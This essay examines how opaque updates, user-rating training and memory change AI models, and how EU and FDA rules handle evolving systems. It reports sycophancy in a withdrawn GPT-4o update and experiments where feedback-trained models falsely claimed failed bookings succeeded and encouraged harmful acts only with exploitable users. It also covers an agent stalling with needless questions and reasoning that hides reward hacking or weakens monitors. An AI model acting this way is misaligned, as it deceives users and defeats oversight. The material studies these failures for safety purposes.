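so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Further training makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs the developer nothing, but it concerns a single answer with no alternative beside it.

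OpenAI explains on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that it may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. OpenAI also wrote in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's default model until May 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on problems that benchmarks don't always catch. This could mean that ratings served as a reward in training, or only that staff read complaints and decided what to fix.

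New versions arrive every few months or faster. GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, had five major updates in its first year. In February 2026 OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant without changing its name. In May it made a new model the default (*GPT-5.5 Instant*, 2026). On 26 October it began rolling out GPT-6.1 Terra for work and coding, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can change every five hours.

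ChatGPT's memory has also changed. At its launch in April 2024, it mainly stored what users explicitly asked it to remember. A year later OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats, and in June 2026 it introduced a more capable version, described in *Dreaming*, that is meant to keep memories current. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant with an outdated memory recommends takeaway food in Singapore to someone who has already returned to California. Because users no longer choose everything the system stores, they may not know what an answer is based on. If this month's answer differs from last month's, they can't easily tell whether the model or the memory changed, which makes update opacity worse.

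### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

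OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report testing it by retraining the model without the ratings.

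User ratings are a useful signal, but they can teach a model to flatter. Suppose training combines a score for quality with a score for how much users like an answer. An honest answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order reverses at about 43%, so a small change in the ratings' share near that point can change which answer the model learns to prefer.

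OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training rewarded good ratings, so a flattering model would do well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

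OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little about the changes. In its first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin", but he compared OpenAI's later, longer account to a good post-mortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025). In that account, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

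Talking to GPT-4o could not have replaced that account. The model could explain its advice to a user, but it presumably had no access to a record of which reward signals had shaped it.

### Learning to please simulated users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced more extreme behaviour in simulations, which they describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with these users, and the researchers trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

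In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful plans such as taking drugs or stealing, and within a few rounds it learned to encourage them.

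Not everyone would realistically reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tested a population in which most users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A developer could easily miss this, because a random sample of 20 conversations would include none of these users about two times in three (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model.

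The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking setting, however, it stopped the assistant from lying but taught it to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

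Williams and colleagues used simulated users and partly designed their feedback to be exploitable, so the experiments can't show how common such behaviour would be in a real product. The GPT-4o update suggests that real ratings can push a model in the same direction. More recently, Cursor has trained Composer on real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers. This avoids one weakness of Williams's experiments but doesn't remove the incentive to game user feedback. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's account, Composer learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, presumably because an edit it never made couldn't count against it. This is much milder than encouraging drug use, and a programmer could easily mistake it for diligence.

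Williams and colleagues also had the trained models write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Training had rewarded only the answers, but it changed the reasoning too. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers studied selected examples and didn't measure how often each pattern occurred, but these examples give reason to doubt that a model's own explanation will reveal how training changed it.

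### A written reason is another output

A feature attribution is a calculation about a model, so anyone who has the lender's weights, the applicant's figures and the averages can check it. But the model generates a written explanation in the same way as the answer, so the explanation may not match what determined the answer. If users rate the explanation too, training will favour the reasons they like. Attributions can also mislead, but training on ratings doesn't change how they are defined.

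Many assistants now write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. This can be more informative than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses the reasoning as input when it writes the answer. Researchers can test how much the answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks, so a model sometimes depends on its written steps and sometimes would have given the same answer without them.

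Even reasoning that affects the answer can leave out something important. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user admires a certain laptop brand, recommends that brand and cites its battery life. The battery may well be good, but the user can't tell from the explanation whether the remembered preference determined the recommendation. A better check is to ask again in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off, so that ChatGPT doesn't use its memories. If the recommendation changes, the memory probably mattered. Repeating both versions a few times makes the check more reliable, because an assistant can answer the same question differently by chance.

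### Hints that change the answer

Researchers run a similar check on a large scale. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume the hint caused the switch and look for the hint in the model's reasoning. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

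According to Young's summary, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When they trained models to exploit hints for reward, the reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% overall. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful. The table shows the percentage of switched answers with faithful reasoning for five of the kinds of hint, as judged by two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

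| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A phrase search counts almost all the reasoning as acknowledging the professor hint, while the other method counts only about half. This is probably because a model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion, which a phrase search would still count. The figures also depend on how the hints are worded. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, and one likely reason is that Young's hints were more explicit. The higher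 rates in 2026 are therefore not evidence that models have become more open about their reasons.

Some explanations may have omitted the hint because the answer changed by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If another 186 switched by chance after the hint about an earlier conversation, they would make up over a quarter of its 650 cases. Excluding them could raise the rate for that hint from 35.5% to as much as 50%.

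That would still be low, and of the hints, this one most resembles a stored memory. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If memories work the same way, models will seldom mention the useful ones in their reasoning.

Users who read only the final answer see even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to mention the hint again.

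Young's models are not the most capable ones of 2026, and the newest seem to have more control over what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of whether models can alter their reasoning when told to. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions about 61% of the time, compared with about 16% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability makes Astra's reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that Astra leaves more out in ordinary use. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

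### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

A model's written reasoning can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and many colleagues, accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed but recommends monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods.

The usefulness of the reasoning depends on who reads it. Suppose a stored memory determines 20% of an assistant's answers, and the reasoning also mentions the memory in 5% of the answers where it made no difference. The table shows the probability that the memory determined a particular answer.

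| Share of real influences that the reasoning mentions | If the reasoning mentions the memory | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 7% |
| 25% | 56% | 16% |

In both cases, a mention of an influence is informative. But if the reasoning mentions only a quarter of real influences, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that a factor influenced the answer from 20% to just 16%, so it shouldn't reassure a user.

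A developer can read many conversations. If the same hidden influence affects 20 of them, and the model's stated reasoning has a 25% chance of mentioning it in each, the developer has a 99.7% chance of seeing it mentioned at least once, provided the omissions are independent. If the chance of a mention is 2%, that figure falls to 33%. Incomplete reasoning can therefore help a developer find a fault while telling a user little about one answer. But even the developer can't rely on it to reveal the kind of behaviour that models learned by exploiting hints for reward.

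Korbak and colleagues also warn that this source of evidence is fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Rewarding a model for reasoning that users or monitors like would be an obvious risk, because the text could improve while the behaviour stayed much the same. Dembinsky and colleagues saw a similar effect when they penalised image classifiers for bad attributions. The attributions improved, but the classifiers' behaviour changed little.

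### Change notes, editable memory and behaviour tests

The reasons an assistant gives can't reliably show how it has changed, so users need other evidence, the simplest being change notes. When OpenAI altered GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, it told users to expect responses "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-4o users got no such notice in April 2025. However, a description of tone doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or which users the change affects.

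Error figures help users if they include the actual rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects like medicine and law. That could mean a fall from 40 invented claims per 100 answers to 19, or from 4 to 1.9. Someone deciding whether to check an answer about medication needs to know the actual rate.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to list saved memories and past chats that it used for an answer, and users can correct or delete them. This list helps users find an outdated fact, such as a trip that has ended, better than a written explanation does. But it doesn't show how much each item affected the answer, and OpenAI warns that it may omit some factors, including past chats that the system searched and used. Removing a fact can also take several steps, because deleting a chat doesn't necessarily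 delete a memory created from it. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

A fixed behaviour test could reveal that a new version had become more flattering, which change notes and editable memory might not. Testers might ask 200 factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after the user states a wrong opinion, and count how often the assistant abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. A rise from 12% of the questions with the old version to 30% with the new one would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test does not depend on users' ratings or the model's account of itself. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it could publish the same measurements in the change notes for every version.

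A test like this would still miss a model that behaved badly with only 2% of users. Testers would also have to vary the user's background, for example by asking the same question as an independent person and as someone who depends heavily on the assistant. Williams and colleagues point out that tests may need to use conversations like those in the training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

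Outside testers also need time to test both versions. OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.3 Instant available for three months after replacing it, but only for paying users. That is long enough for a hospital or a newspaper to run its own questions through both models. If an agent can change every five hours, an outsider could hardly finish a careful comparison before the next release, so the developer would have to run the same tests automatically on each version and publish the results.

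## What the law requires when a system keeps changing

Users and outside testers usually learn only what a developer chooses to publish about an update. In the European Union, the main law that could force companies to disclose more is the AI Act of 2024. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop a system and sell it or put it into service (such as a firm that sells a credit model), and on deployers, which use the system at work (such as the bank that runs that model). The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include many AI systems in medical devices and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, credit scoring that can deny people a loan.

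Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) that the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready.

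### Duties for systems that go on learning

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

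The Act requires this information to reach the deployer, which may be a hospital rather than the doctor who uses the system. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines software that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay, to help coordinators decide whom to move to another ward. Clinicians make the decision, but the Act focuses on providers and deployers and rarely addresses the needs of the people using the system. Hummel and colleagues think explanation methods can help companies meet the transparency and oversight requirements but cannot replace risk management or legal assessment.

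Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Awareness is a modest aim, since many people in the experiments on reliance skipped the explanations or followed wrong advice. A system that makes doctors record their own judgement before they see its output would probably reduce automation bias more than a warning in training.

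If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The lender that stopped lending to people with short account histories has this problem, and approving a few applicants at random would reduce it.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for such bias. Data protection law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, but the new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. For deployers, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. But under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers are allowed to look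 for bias, not required to.

The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that requires a new assessment. Applying that test means comparing the changed system with its initial assessment, which an older system may never have had. A bank could therefore struggle to tell whether years of retraining on customers' data have brought its model under the rules.

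### Changes planned in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does the assessment itself or uses an outside body. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

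Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned, had assessed at the start and recorded in the technical documentation, because a system that keeps learning would be impractical if every update required a new assessment. For example, a lender's supplier might plan to retrain its model every month on new repayment records and commit to keeping accuracy above 85% and the gap in approval rates below a set limit. A monthly update within those limits would not need a new assessment, but one that broke them could.

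In practice, the line between routine maintenance and a substantial modification is unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that retrains its job-screening system on the latest year of applications. The new data are of the same kind as before, but the differences in accuracy between demographic groups may change slightly. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

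Providers also choose how broad a plan to submit, and CERRE points out that this choice determines who will have to repeat assessments later. A broad plan saves the provider work, but a plan that allows almost any change would protect nobody. CERRE suggests publishing lists of changes that do and don't count, like those that already exist for medical software. It also notes that EU product guidance doesn't require companies to repeat tests on parts that a modification leaves unaffected, so a new assessment is less of a burden than it sounds. The analysis appeared in a series that CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to, so its concern about burdens on industry is unsurprising, though the ambiguity is real.

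Chat assistants fit this scheme badly because they usually have no assessed purpose to compare with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The legal position is much less clear when personnel staff ask the same assistant to compare two candidates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar exception for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the plan originally had two parts, a specification of the changes the manufacturer expects to make and a protocol for making them safely. In its final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the FDA also asks for an assessment of the plan's benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

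A manufacturer of stroke-detection software might plan to retrain it every quarter on scans from newer machines. Its protocol could require each new version to find at least 90% of strokes overall and 85% in every age group, with the old version staying in use if the new one fails. The FDA guidance also recommends that the device's labelling tell users that such a plan exists and what has changed under it. An account of actual changes is more useful to a doctor than an advance list of possible ones, provided the doctor rereads the labelling after an update.

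### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The AI Act also gives rights to people who don't use the system themselves. Under Article 86, if a decision significantly affects someone and was based on a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one for credit scoring, that person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. The deployer must explain the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision.

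The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page says the article applies from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the Omnibus postponed the article that defines high-risk systems and the rules that would give deployers the information they need. A borrower who is refused a loan could argue that the right to an explanation already exists, a bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and courts may have to settle the dispute.

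Borrowers already have a related right under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

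The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

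The lender could therefore explain to the applicant who scored 4.6 under its original model that an income of 5.67 would have brought approval. The lender has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so if it has since retrained the model, it needs the version it used for the decision, or at least a full record of how that version worked. The explanation doesn't guarantee that the same income would bring approval under the new version.

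The court's ruling concerns decisions with no meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer makes with a model's help. Neither right expressly covers updates to the model. If a bank approved a customer last year and refused them this year on identical figures, the customer can ask why this year's application failed, but the bank could answer accurately without mentioning that the model had changed.

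### Separating a better model from easier patients

A regulator that allows planned changes has to judge whether each one worked. This is difficult when the patients change along with the model, because a higher score could mean the model has improved or the new cases are easier. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, FDA researchers Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) propose three measurements for judging changes under these conditions, but the paper is a research proposal, not a requirement.

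Suppose a hospital keeps last year's test data and scores two versions of a model on patients from last year and this year, using AUROC, where higher is better.

| | Last year's patients | This year's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| New version | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Comparing each version with the patients of its own time gives 0.80 and then 0.78, as though the update had done slight harm. The three measurements give a clearer picture:

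- Learning is the new version's score on current data minus the old version's score on the same data: 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08.
- Potential is the drop the old version suffers when the data change: 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.
- Retention is the new version's score on earlier data, here 0.74.

The change in the ordinary score equals learning minus potential, or 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02. The update therefore recovered most of what the hospital would have lost by keeping the old version. But the new version does worse than the old one on patients like last year's, which matters if such patients still come in. With several earlier datasets, retention is a weighted average that favours recent ones. At the rate Burgon and colleagues chose, the more recent of two earlier datasets would get a weight of about 62% and the older one about 38%.

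They tested the measurements on X-rays by gradually replacing one patient population with another over four updates. When the whole network could adapt, learning closely followed potential. When only the last layer could change, learning never reached potential and the ordinary score declined, although retention stayed fairly stable. In a third experiment, with two changes of population, the best score came when potential was lowest, which suggests that the score was due more to easier data than to improvement in the model.

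These simulations used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so real data would be messier. The hospital also has to keep its old test data. The measurements are still useful to a regulator, because they show whether an update was worth making. But they are averages over all patients, and a doctor needs to know which patients' results to treat differently.

### Permitted changes that matter to users

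A change can mislead the people who use a system even when it is lawful, well tested and beneficial overall. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with software for emergency stroke care, which recommends treating a patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre or monitoring them. After eight months of use, new software in the hospitals' scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, and the update needs no new assessment. But the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often.

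Their example shows the practical harm of update opacity. A junior doctor handles a case four days after the system changes, without knowing about the change. The patient should have been transferred but stays for monitoring and deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

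Whether a system needs reassessment depends on whether it still meets the requirements it was approved under. But users also need to know whether to treat today's output differently from last month's. A security fault could require a new assessment without changing any diagnoses, while a small permitted shift in a threshold could change what a doctor should do for dozens of patients.

The gap widens when systems depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss more emergencies. Since nobody has changed the second system, the ward staff would have no reason to expect a notice.

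### Levels of performance and thresholds for notices

To close this gap, Ferrario and Hatherley propose separating the limits that trigger legal action from those that trigger a message to users. The provider first draws up a profile of properties, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and specifies how to measure each. The measurements at time t form a list of numbers, m(t).

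A function L then assigns the list to one of a few levels:

T(t) = L(m(t))

If accuracy were the only property, the top level might be above 0.9 and the middle level from 0.68 to 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 would not change the system's level, but a fall below 0.9 would require action, such as restoring the old version or reassessing the new one. Levels are more practical than a continuous scale because small fluctuations usually don't lead to action, though a system at 0.901 could fall below 0.9 by chance.

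Within a level, a second rule decides whether to tell users:

if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, send a notice

Here t₀ is the time of release, tᵢ is the time of an update, Δ measures how far the profile has moved, and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the measurements.

Suppose a stroke system handles 1,000 patients, 200 of them over 75, and an accuracy of at least 90% puts it in the top level.

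| | Release version | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, 800 patients aged 75 or under | 64 (8%) | 40 (5%) |
| Errors, 200 patients over 75 | 20 (10%) | 36 (18%) |
| Overall accuracy | 91.6% | 92.4% |

Accuracy has risen and the level hasn't changed, but errors among the older patients have risen by 80%. A profile containing only accuracy has changed by 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so nobody gets a notice. If the profile also includes each group's error rate, it has changed by 0.008 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.118, and the doctors get a notice. A threshold can therefore help only if the provider has first decided to measure the groups separately.

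The rule has two weaknesses. First, it compares every update with the release version, which may no longer be the one users know. If the next update returned errors among older patients to 10% and everything else to its original value, the distance from the release version would be zero. No notice would go out, even though doctors had just learned to distrust the system on these patients. Comparing each update with the version described in the last notice would fix this and still catch many small changes that add up. Second, the rule runs only when the system itself is updated, so it would miss the ward alarm whose inputs changed. Running it monthly as well would cover such cases.

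### Who sets the thresholds, and who reads the notices

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can set the measurements and thresholds for every system, and they want providers and deployers to choose them case by case and record their reasons. This is sensible, but it gives the provider a lot of discretion. In the stroke example, the provider could weight each group's change by its share of patients. The total would then be 0.008 + 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.048, just under the threshold, so a notice would no longer be required. Under this seemingly reasonable weighting, a small group has to suffer a larger change before anyone is notified.

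Providers have reason to prefer few notices, since each one could worry customers or serve as evidence in court. A regulator could set a minimum, such as requiring a notice for any large rise in one group's error rate, regardless of the overall rate. Hospitals could then choose lower thresholds for the decisions their staff find hardest. Doctors should be involved too, because they know which changes would alter what they do.

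A very low threshold would produce false alarms. If the true error rate for older patients stayed at 10% and the provider tested each version on a different sample of 200, the measured rates would differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten. With samples of 50, this would happen about four times in ten. Testing both versions on the same patients would remove much of this random variation, and fewer false alarms would give staff more reason to read each alert.

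Ferrario and Hatherley want notices to appear inside the software that doctors already use, with a fuller summary one click away and a complete record for auditors. Their sample banner contains the date and a notice that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 "may differ from previous behaviour". It is short enough to read in an emergency, but doctors can't tell from it whether the recommendations have improved or worsened. People tend to expect updates to be improvements, so a vague banner could make doctors rely more on the system where it had got worse. A banner stating that errors for patients over 75 had risen from 10% to 18% would take no longer to read.

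They also want users or organisations to acknowledge notices, and argue that later decisions are then made under conditions of appropriate reliance. This goes too far, because a click shows only that a notice appeared on someone's screen. A busy doctor may click without reading, and the provider could later use the click to shift blame. The proposal is better on notices the provider decides not to send, because the provider must document that decision and answer for it.

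Nobody has tested this scheme with users, and Ferrario and Hatherley list such tests as future work. A hospital could test it by checking whether doctors override the system's mistakes on older patients more often after a notice. If they don't, sending more notices is unlikely to help. The hospital could instead ask the provider to keep the release version for patients over 75 and use the update for everyone else. In the example, that would leave 60 errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 76 for the update alone, and doctors wouldn't have to remember a warning.
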